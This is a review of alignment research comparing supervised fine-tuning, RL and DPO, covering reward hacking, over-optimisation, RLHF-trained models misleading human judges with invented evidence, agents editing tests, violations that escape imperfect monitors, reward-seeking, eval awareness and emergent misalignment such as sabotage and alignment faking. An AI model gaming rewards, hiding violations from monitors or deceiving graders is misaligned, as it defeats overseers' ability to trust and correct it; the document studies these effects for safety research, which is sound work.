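Li and colleagues then tested the method on agentic misalignment, using conversations without tools for the SFT stage. Misalignment fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. SFT alone, on example answers with written reasoning, reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. With enough of these examples, SFT alone did about as well as the full method on Qwen3-32B, so the main benefit for that model may be needing less SFT data.

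Explanations also made the rules harder to misuse. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases when the specification contained only rules, 12% when Li and colleagues added more detailed rules, and 2% when they instead explained the reasons for the rules.

### Evidence that RL improves safety

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI combined SFT and RL to train its first reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI gave a model the relevant safety rules, had it reason about them while answering a prompt, and removed the rules from the prompt before running SFT on the result. This taught the model to recall the rules on its own. In the RL stage, a reward model with access to the rules then scored new answers.

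The resulting model, o1, was harder to trick than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. In one example, a user encoded a request for payment methods that the police couldn't trace. The model decoded it, recognised the trick and refused. o1 also reasons better than GPT-4o, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the safety training. OpenAI's paper also compared SFT alone, RL alone and the two together. It concluded that SFT gives the model a strong tendency to reason about safety, and that RL refines this reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) suggests that models trained this way can retain unsafe behaviour from the original model.

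*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT and RL more directly as ways to make reasoning models safer. SFT used existing datasets of safe answers with written reasoning. RL used only the prompts from one of these datasets, STAR-1, and an existing reward model scored the policy's own answers. The table shows two safety scores, where higher is better, and accuracy on two reasoning tests.

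| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| | SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5% | 42.6% |
| | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| | RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| | SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0% | 67.6% |
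| | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| | RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

RL had the best safety scores for both models and usually preserved reasoning at least as well as SFT. But its lead over SFT on the STAR-1 dataset was only 0.02 to 0.07, while the choice of SFT dataset changed the scores by 0.22 to 0.39. SFT on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe. STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model benefited because another DeepSeek model had written the answers in STAR-1. RL avoids this dependence on another model's answers because each model learns from its own.

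Jia and colleagues also looked at words such as "wait" and "but", where a model may change direction in its reasoning. On harmful prompts, both methods made the model more certain about what to write at these points, and RL did so slightly more than SFT. On mathematics, SFT increased the model's certainty more than RL did. They take this as a sign that RL discourages unsafe lines of thought while leaving the model free to explore solutions to other problems.

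RL had information from the reward model that SFT lacked, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses risky requests, but the study did not test whether the RL models also refused harmless requests more often, so some of the apparent safety gain could be excessive caution.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin et al., 2026) found that long lists of safety rules made models less helpful and didn't reliably make them safer. Simple rules illustrated with example cases worked better. RL on the model's own reasoning about such cases reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. As in the Claude experiments, the way developers explained good conduct affected how well it generalised.

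### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things, so their results can all be true of the same model. The Gemini comparison and the first part of *Value Drifts* measure the effect of later training that wasn't designed to change the values being measured. The experiments with a wider value gap, and those in *Beyond SFT*, measure what later training can do when its data or rewards target the behaviour.

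SFT also has an advantage in these comparisons because it comes before RL. A pretrained model has no settled way of answering questions, so the first stage that teaches it to be an assistant is likely to cause the largest change. Later stages start from a model that already behaves roughly as the developer wants. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests after SFT, RL can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points, even if RL alone could have taught much of the same behaviour.

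The studies also count different things as values. *Value Drifts* measures opinions on political and moral topics, which a model can pick up from the typical tone of its examples. Refusing a disguised request also takes skill in working out what the user wants. RL can improve that skill without changing what the model is inclined to do once it understands the request. In the business-plan example, a model may already be inclined towards honesty after SFT but often miss the flaw. Rewarding it for pointing out flaws would make it more honest in practice, mainly by improving its analysis of plans.

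Developers can measure how much each stage contributes in their own training by preparing four versions of a model: one with safety examples in SFT, one with safety rewards in RL, one with both, and one with neither. Testing all four on opinions, refusals and agentic tasks would show whether the two stages produce the same conduct or add to each other's effects. The RL rewards would need to differ clearly between good and bad conduct. Otherwise, the test would show only that RL doesn't change values when its rewards don't depend on them.

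## How do models exploit rewards, and does avoiding RL prevent it?

A score only approximates what a developer wants, so training can raise the score in ways the developer never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gave an early example from a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so its best strategy was to go in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race (DeepMind, 2020).

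Avoiding RL doesn't solve the problem. DPO-style methods need no separate reward model, but the models they train also give worse answers when optimized too heavily on imperfect preferences. SFT has no score to exploit, but a model can still learn to cheat from examples that contain cheating.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a simple case in which the score is an answer's true quality X plus a random error Z. If X and Z are independent and follow bell curves, the average quality of answers that score s is

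$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)$$

If the errors vary as much as quality does, half of any improvement in the score is a real improvement in quality, and optimising such a score never makes answers worse.

Quality can fall when the reward model's errors are concentrated in one kind of answer. Suppose the model in the business-plan example gives honest feedback 20% of the time, praise backed by invented market figures 0.1% of the time, and plain flattery the rest of the time. The reward model correctly scores honest feedback 1 and plain flattery 0, but it wrongly scores praise with invented figures 2. The table shows how the optimal RLHF policy changes as the KL penalty β gets weaker.

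| β | Honest replies | Invented figures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 11% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 57% | 42% | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 99% | 1.99 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while honesty rises and then collapses. The reward model judged 99.9% of the original model's replies correctly, so testing it on ordinary samples would probably have missed the flaw.

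### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

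The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The change in the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a' - b'd)$$

where a, b, a′ and b′ are constants fitted to the data. The second formula is for best-of-n sampling, which trains nothing and simply picks the highest-scoring of n answers. In both, the first constant describes how quickly quality improves at the start, and the second how quickly over-optimisation eats into the gain. For RL, the peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is three times b, that is a KL divergence of about 55, and by about 400 the policy is no better than when it started.

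Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, and its quality peaked at about the same KL divergence.

More surprisingly, the KL penalty made little difference to the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, so adding one was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings, and an explicit penalty did help in the small experiment by Xu and colleagues described earlier.

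RL also wasn't uniquely prone to over-optimisation. It moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain, but at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the two methods had similar gold scores, and RL's peak gold score was higher.

Selecting outputs with an imperfect score can do harm even without training. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used an imperfect verifier to choose among a robot's possible actions. On a frying-pan placement task, raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true reward fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. Over all 60 test cases, though, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, so selecting from more candidates can help on average and still produce bad results on particular tasks.

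### The same curve in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that stops increasing the margin between preferred and rejected summaries once it is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

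With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model, and the formula Gao and colleagues had found for RL fitted this curve well. With a weak penalty, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest of the first pass. The problem was least severe with IPO and most severe for the 1-billion-parameter model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it, so the models weren't just exploiting a preference for long answers.

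The cause is somewhat different from that in RLHF, where the policy generates new answers and training reinforces those that the reward model overrates. DPO doesn't generate new answers during training, but its loss can reach its minimum even if most of the probability goes to an answer that no labeller has seen, as in the earlier example with three answers. Rafailov and colleagues show that this can also happen when labellers disagree about a pair. Because the policy itself defines the implicit reward, setting that reward too high for an unseen answer immediately makes the answer more common.

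This is hard to detect from DPO's training statistics. At a given model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear link between how accurately a policy's implicit reward ranked pairs and how good its summaries were. Developers therefore have to judge samples from several points in training, even though DPO itself doesn't require sampling from the model.

### What RLHF did to human judges

Those experiments used language models instead of human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether real people would notice the difference. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They trained both with SFT, then PPO. They then asked 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with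 ten minutes for each. The people judging answers saw only two options per question, so guessing would have been right half the time.

The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on careful human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest unit tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The table shows what changed with RLHF.

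| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | How often people judged wrongly | How often people approved a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

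RLHF made the models more convincing but hardly more correct. The judges were no less careful afterward. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote more tests.

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the RLHF version's inventions were more believable and its arguments were less often contradictory. The RLHF version of the programming model wrote programs that were more convoluted, which led judges to rely on their own simple tests. Wrong programs often passed all of those tests, even though the judges wrote the tests after training had finished.

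When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, so the problem was mainly the score rather than PPO. The judges also had limited time, and the study doesn't show how well people with more time or better tools would have done.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between looking informative and being right. A model was trained to write biographies with a reward that counted both detail and correctness. RL raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96, while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The model had learned to pad its biographies with plausible but often false dates, places and institutions.

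### When tests can be exploited

Replacing a reward model with a test stops models from earning rewards through persuasive wording, but they can still exploit other flaws. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training agents on programming tasks where copies of the reference solution were still available in the working environment. In one early run, agents exploited such leaks in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The second figure matters more for training because a policy gradient makes rewarded attempts more likely. The developers removed the leaks they found and protected the test files.

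### Comparing answers instead of scoring them one at a time

Developers can also change how they compute the score. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, a model that questions other models to uncover unwanted behaviour. They published the study, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in October 2026.

The researchers first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then used background instructions to give the target models a hidden behaviour, and switched to a pass-or-fail reward. The auditor trained this way learned to state conclusions it hadn't established, and its questioning became aggressive and manipulative.

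Rewards based on comparisons were harder to exploit. A judge read two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and decided which was better. Keeping the target and scenario the same likely helped because the judge had to focus on the quality of the investigations. A dramatic claim stands out less when the judge can check it against a second report.

Rosu and Wang found that the auditor also needed harmless targets in training to keep false alarms rare, and their best version used them for half of each batch. An auditor that always raises the alarm is always right if every training target hides something, but it is wrong half the time if half of them hide nothing.

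| | Haiku 4.5 after training | Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its realism score improved from 4.6, although no reward targeted it. Its skill also carried over to a harder test, in which the target models had learned their hidden behaviour through fine-tuning.

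These results support using comparisons as a reward within RL, which is different from training with DPO on stored pairs. They cover only three passes over the training data, so the auditor might still learn to exploit the judge with more training. The lesson about harmless cases probably applies more widely. For example, if a model is rewarded for refusing dangerous requests, its training also needs to include harmless requests, or it can earn the maximum reward by refusing everything.

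### Penalties from an imperfect monitor

Many developers add a monitor, a model or program that looks for rule-breaking and lowers the reward when it finds any. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives this creates. Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task and loses P if the monitor catches it breaking a safety rule, which happens with probability q. If it succeeds with probability s₁ when it follows the rule and s₂ when it breaks it, breaking the rule earns more on average when

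$$s_2 - qP > s_1$$

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for success and loses 2 if a monitor catches it breaking the rules. It succeeds 40% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time outside them. Breaking the rules earns more on average only if the monitor catches fewer than a quarter of violations, so a monitor that catches 40% is good enough at first. But if training makes the agent's violations harder to detect and the rate drops to 10%, breaking the rules earns more under the same reward. This is why Baum argues that more training can make an agent less safe, and that improving the monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to break the rules.

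The same incentive can shape an agent's reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning. When an agent convinces itself that a rule doesn't apply and then earns a high reward, a policy gradient reinforces the excuse along with the action. Separate safety training may not correct this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow the rules only during safety training.

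A companion paper, *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026), compares an agent that always follows a rule with one that follows it only where someone would notice a violation. Training treats the two identically whenever violations would be noticed. If an unnoticed violation is the only way to complete a task, the second agent earns more reward. For rules that no gain should outweigh, Baum and colleagues recommend making the violation impossible, for instance by withholding access. They also suggest reducing the reward for finishing a task regardless of how it is done, so that agents lose less reward by honestly reporting failure.

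Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns which behaviour a reward favours, not what a particular model learns. RL can only reinforce violations that the agent tries, and an agent with good habits from SFT may rarely try any. Evidence on how current models behave is mixed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five gamed the test, in 88% of episodes overall, and some justified it by treating the prohibition as a rule for normal cases, which looks like the motivated reasoning Baum describes. But when the researchers added one sentence stating which instruction had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, so much of the cheating depended on unclear instructions. According to a report covered in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*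 (2026), the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are also far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Confining hacks to parts that can be removed

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor without putting its verdict into the reward. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons. One set is meant to hold the wanted behaviour, and developers delete the other after training. The monitor decides only which set learns from each answer:

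| Source of the answer | Neurons to keep | Neurons to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, not flagged | learn | learn |
| Main task, flagged as a hack | don't learn | learn at double strength |
| Separate task with no known hacks | learn | switched off |

A flagged answer keeps its full reward, so training doesn't reward the model for hiding a hack from the monitor. The separate task trains the model to work without the neurons that developers will delete.

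The main RL experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model also returned the code that checked its answer. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, by removing one of the puzzle's constraints, or by solving an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first. With a penalty for detected hacks, the model stopped replacing the check but removed constraints in about 26% of its attempts, so the monitor no longer detected any hacks.

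With GRAFT, the full model replaced the check in up to 38% of attempts during training. After Ward and colleagues deleted the second set of neurons, the model almost never cheated in any way, and its success rate on a version of the task without loopholes was about 16 points higher than the starting model's. When they instead trained both sets on all answers and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the method needed to control which neurons learned from which answers.

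Part of the reason may be that a model already earning full reward through a detectable hack would gain little from finding another. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked in some smaller tasks where the model kept using undetected hacks throughout training.

GRAFT needs honest solutions to reinforce, and the full model produces none if it ends up cheating on every attempt. GRAFT can also fail if undetected hacks have little in common with detected ones. Deleting neurons may also remove useful skills, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty. Without the practice described above, performance fell almost to zero in two of six small test tasks. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail and used simple monitors with fixed blind spots, so the results don't show how often developers would need GRAFT or how well it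 works with a language model as the monitor.

### How SFT copies hacks

During SFT, a model can't discover a trick and earn a reward for it, but the examples may already contain tricks, especially if another model wrote them. Choosing the examples with automatic tests makes this more likely, because a successful trick passes the tests by definition.

Ward and colleagues tested SFT on programming tasks, using a dataset in which half of the example solutions cheated. They assumed a developer could identify a fifth of the cheating examples. Removing those still leaves a dataset in which about 44% of the examples cheat, and a model trained on it cheated noticeably more often than one trained on perfectly filtered data. A model trained with a version of GRAFT for SFT did better. When told to cheat, it never did so on 99 new tasks, while the model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about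 30% of them. This comparison comes from a single training run per method, and developers don't always want a model that ignores an explicit instruction.

Filtering out visible violations may not be enough either. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, koghuashvili (2026) reported that three different student models learned to rationalise after SFT on the answers of a model that favoured gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. This could happen even when the training examples covered only dilemmas where either choice was allowed, so no example broke a rule. Such habits can matter beyond the original task, since Ward and colleagues cite research suggesting that reward hacking can lead to deception and sabotage.

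SFT can also make hacking more likely during RL. In the arithmetic experiment, Ward and colleagues ran SFT on data that included some cheating, and the model then cheated in 4.7% of attempts. Ordinary RL raised this rate to more than half. Developers who plan to run RL after SFT should therefore check the SFT examples for cheating and measure how often the model cheats before RL begins, because RL can amplify even a rate too low to trouble users.

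## What unrewarded traits does each method spread?

Training can also spread habits that nobody rewarded or meant to teach, even when the reward has no flaw to exploit. RL spreads traits that tend to appear in the model's own high-scoring answers, while SFT spreads traits that are common in the examples. With both methods, training a model on bad answers in a narrow area has made it misbehave much more broadly.

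Animal breeders have long known a similar effect. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) cites this experiment and shows that the equation biologists use for such changes also applies to language models.

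### How a trait spreads with a reward

Suppose we give every answer a trait score s, which is 1 if the answer opens with a compliment and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over the model's answers. A training step multiplies each answer's probability by some factor ω, which is above 1 for answers that become more common. The trait level then changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

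The averages are over the model's answers before the step. The second equality holds because the probabilities still add up to 1 after the step, so ω averages 1. This formula is the main part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The full equation adds a term, E[ωΔs], for changes in the answers' trait scores. That term is zero for a trait we can read from the text, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model writes it. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, where training may change how the model represents a concept.

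Suppose a model gives four equally likely replies to the business plan, and the reward depends only on whether a reply finds the flaw. One step of training then has the following effect.

| Reply | Finds the flaw | Opens with a compliment (s) | ω | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| B | yes | 1 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| C | no | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| D | no | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

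Compliments rise from 75% of replies to 80%, an increase equal to the covariance of 0.05. If training continued until only A and B remained, every reply would open with a compliment. The reward is correct in this example, so changing the reward model wouldn't fix the problem.

Averaging over more samples removes the noise caused by giving every token equal credit, but it does not remove this effect, which Soubki and colleagues call trait hitchhiking. The compliment is correlated with finding the flaw, so more samples make the trend clearer.

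The trait and the reward have to covary among answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model compliments everyone who asks about marketing and nobody who asks about code, and marketing answers score higher. That difference in scores won't make compliments spread, because training changes how the model answers each prompt but not how often people send it.

### Learning to follow bad hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a GRPO-style method on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The prompts included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested, and the researchers varied how often it was right. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

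The trained models answered 512 questions in two versions, each suggesting a different wrong answer. Sycophancy was measured as how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested the other one.

Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion. By the end of training, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or on models trained without suggestions. This makes sense if the questions have four options, as in the researchers' example. A suggestion that is right 25% of the time is then no better than a guess, so following it isn't correlated with higher scores.

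The Price equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the equation is true by definition, this agreement mainly shows that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate its terms. Following a suggestion that is usually right helps the model score, so the trait isn't a pure hitchhiker like the foxes' ears. A developer would still want to know about the trait, since a model that learned it from reliable users would also trust mistaken ones.

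Soubki and colleagues tested this more cleanly in a simulation. They trained a table of probabilities for 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts, and varied how common a trait was among good answers without letting it affect the reward. Training spread the trait when it was more common among good answers and reduced it when it was less common, but couldn't spread it if no answer had it.

They also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during RL on grade-school mathematics. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, but accuracy kept improving after that. A developer who tests for side effects only at the end of training could therefore miss when they began.

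### The same calculation for SFT and DPO

The Price equation applies to any training that changes answers' probabilities. If SFT fits its examples perfectly, the model shows each trait as often as the examples do. So if a writer opens 95% of the examples with a compliment, the model will open 95% of its answers with one, even if compliments have nothing to do with which answers are good. SFT can also introduce a trait that the model almost never showed before, which sampled rewards can hardly do.

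DPO should do little to spread traits that both answers in a pair share, because their effects on training mostly cancel. This happened with stances in the preference data where the two answers expressed similar values.

| Training | A trait tends to spread if it is more common in |
|---|---|
| Policy-gradient RL | the model's high-scoring answers than its low-scoring ones |
| SFT | the examples than the model's own answers |
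| DPO | preferred answers than rejected ones |

These comparisons take little work, because developers already have the answers and scores and only need a way to detect the trait. They are less reliable for DPO, which can shift probability to answers outside the pairs. In all three cases, they can also miss side effects on prompts unlike those in training.

The equation also measures only how much a trait changed, not which part of training changed it. If compliments become more common during a run that mixes coding, chat and safety tasks, the developer still has to find out which tasks reinforced them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it on several RL pipelines. The framework is meant to let developers remove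 the cause of a misaligned trait instead of suppressing the trait afterwards.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward. This is reasonable for compliments, which are easy to recognise. For deception, the penalty would need a detector, and the model might learn to deceive in ways the detector misses.

### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

A reward for correct final answers doesn't directly constrain the wording of the reasoning before them, so the wording can change freely as long as the answers stay correct. Models trained this way have increasingly written strange and seemingly nonsensical phrases in their reasoning. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that RL with verifiable rewards allows unlimited drift of this kind, while SFT does not. SFT examples supply a target for every word, so they constrain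 the model's wording as well as its answers.

In Koller's experiments, drift appeared specifically when RL taught new reasoning tasks that the starting model couldn't be prompted to do. This suggests that RL is less likely to cause drift when it is used to make existing good conduct more reliable. Koller also proves that limiting drift limits expected reward, so developers may have to accept somewhat lower performance if they want to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

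### Reward hacking that spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a more serious side effect. They told a model about possible reward hacks, either in its prompt or in documents used for further pretraining, and then ran RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. After the model learned to cheat on these tasks, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and pretending to share its developers' goals. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks.

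Preventing the hacks avoided this spread. More varied safety training reduced it, and so did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but hacking no longer violates its instructions. The protection may be incomplete, because later research found that such measures can leave misbehaviour that appears only in particular contexts.

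The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce both versions of the experiment outside a company's production training, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports some of the same misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a narrower effect, in which models that learned to hack real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

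### Models that act on what the grader wants

A model can also learn to work out what its grader will reward and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. The agent in the boat race hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. In contrast, a model might consider faking a test result but solve the task properly because it decides the grader would notice. That model is reward-seeking but not hacking, and it loses its reason to behave well when it thinks nobody is checking.

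Good behaviour alone can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards being helpful. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described a grader that rewarded one coding style and users who preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If f is one of the two styles, the measure is

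$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

where R is how often the copy trained on those documents uses f. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users. The documents have to describe a conflict. When they described only one party's preference, models often assumed that the others agreed.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over European Union law grew during the run. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents.

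They also tested honesty with a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
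|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

RL increased the grader's influence on the model rather than simply making the model less honest. The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

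Training that directly rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research trained two models with RL on coding tasks, where they learned to edit the tests. In one of the style tests, the gap in favour of the grader averaged 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

The o3 results come from a single run of one model family, and the tasks were mostly short. The increase was much weaker on two of the four main coding tests. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves.

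### Does RL always make models reward-seeking?

Reward-seeking could spread in the same way as the compliments. If thinking about the grader raises scores on many kinds of task, RL will reinforce it on all of them, whereas a trick that works on only one task gets reinforced only there. *Physics of RL* shows in a simplified mathematical model that reward-seeking can dominate after training, even if it is very rare at first, if the RL tasks are varied enough. This would be a problem for developers, who often add more varied tasks to make good behaviour generalise.

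Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, argues that reward-seeking is now common across models. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little RL, or the wrong kind, for reward-seeking to develop. The documents may also have failed to change the model's beliefs when it wrote code. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the method working, and warn that a negative result on a new model could have either cause.

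A related trait did spread in the same model family. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that differed only by about three extra weeks of RL. The longer-trained version mentioned about twice as often that it might be in a test. A model has to suspect that it is being graded before it can adjust its behaviour for that reason, though it can notice a test without trying to please the grader. So the Olmo result on reward-seeking shows that RL doesn't automatically produce it, but not that longer RL on this model would be safe.

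### Broad misconduct from narrow examples

SFT can have equally surprising side effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect without insecure code. They had GPT-4o write questions with correct and incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any one area made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They counted answers as misaligned only if they were malicious, illegal or unethical, so ordinary mistakes can't explain the result.

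Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This may be partly because models trained on absurd answers often gave absurd replies, which the graders counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. Even so, developers can't rely on harmful training data being easy to spot.

To find out why the effects of such narrow training spread, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features related to bad characters were more active in the misaligned models, and the most important was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made them behave better.

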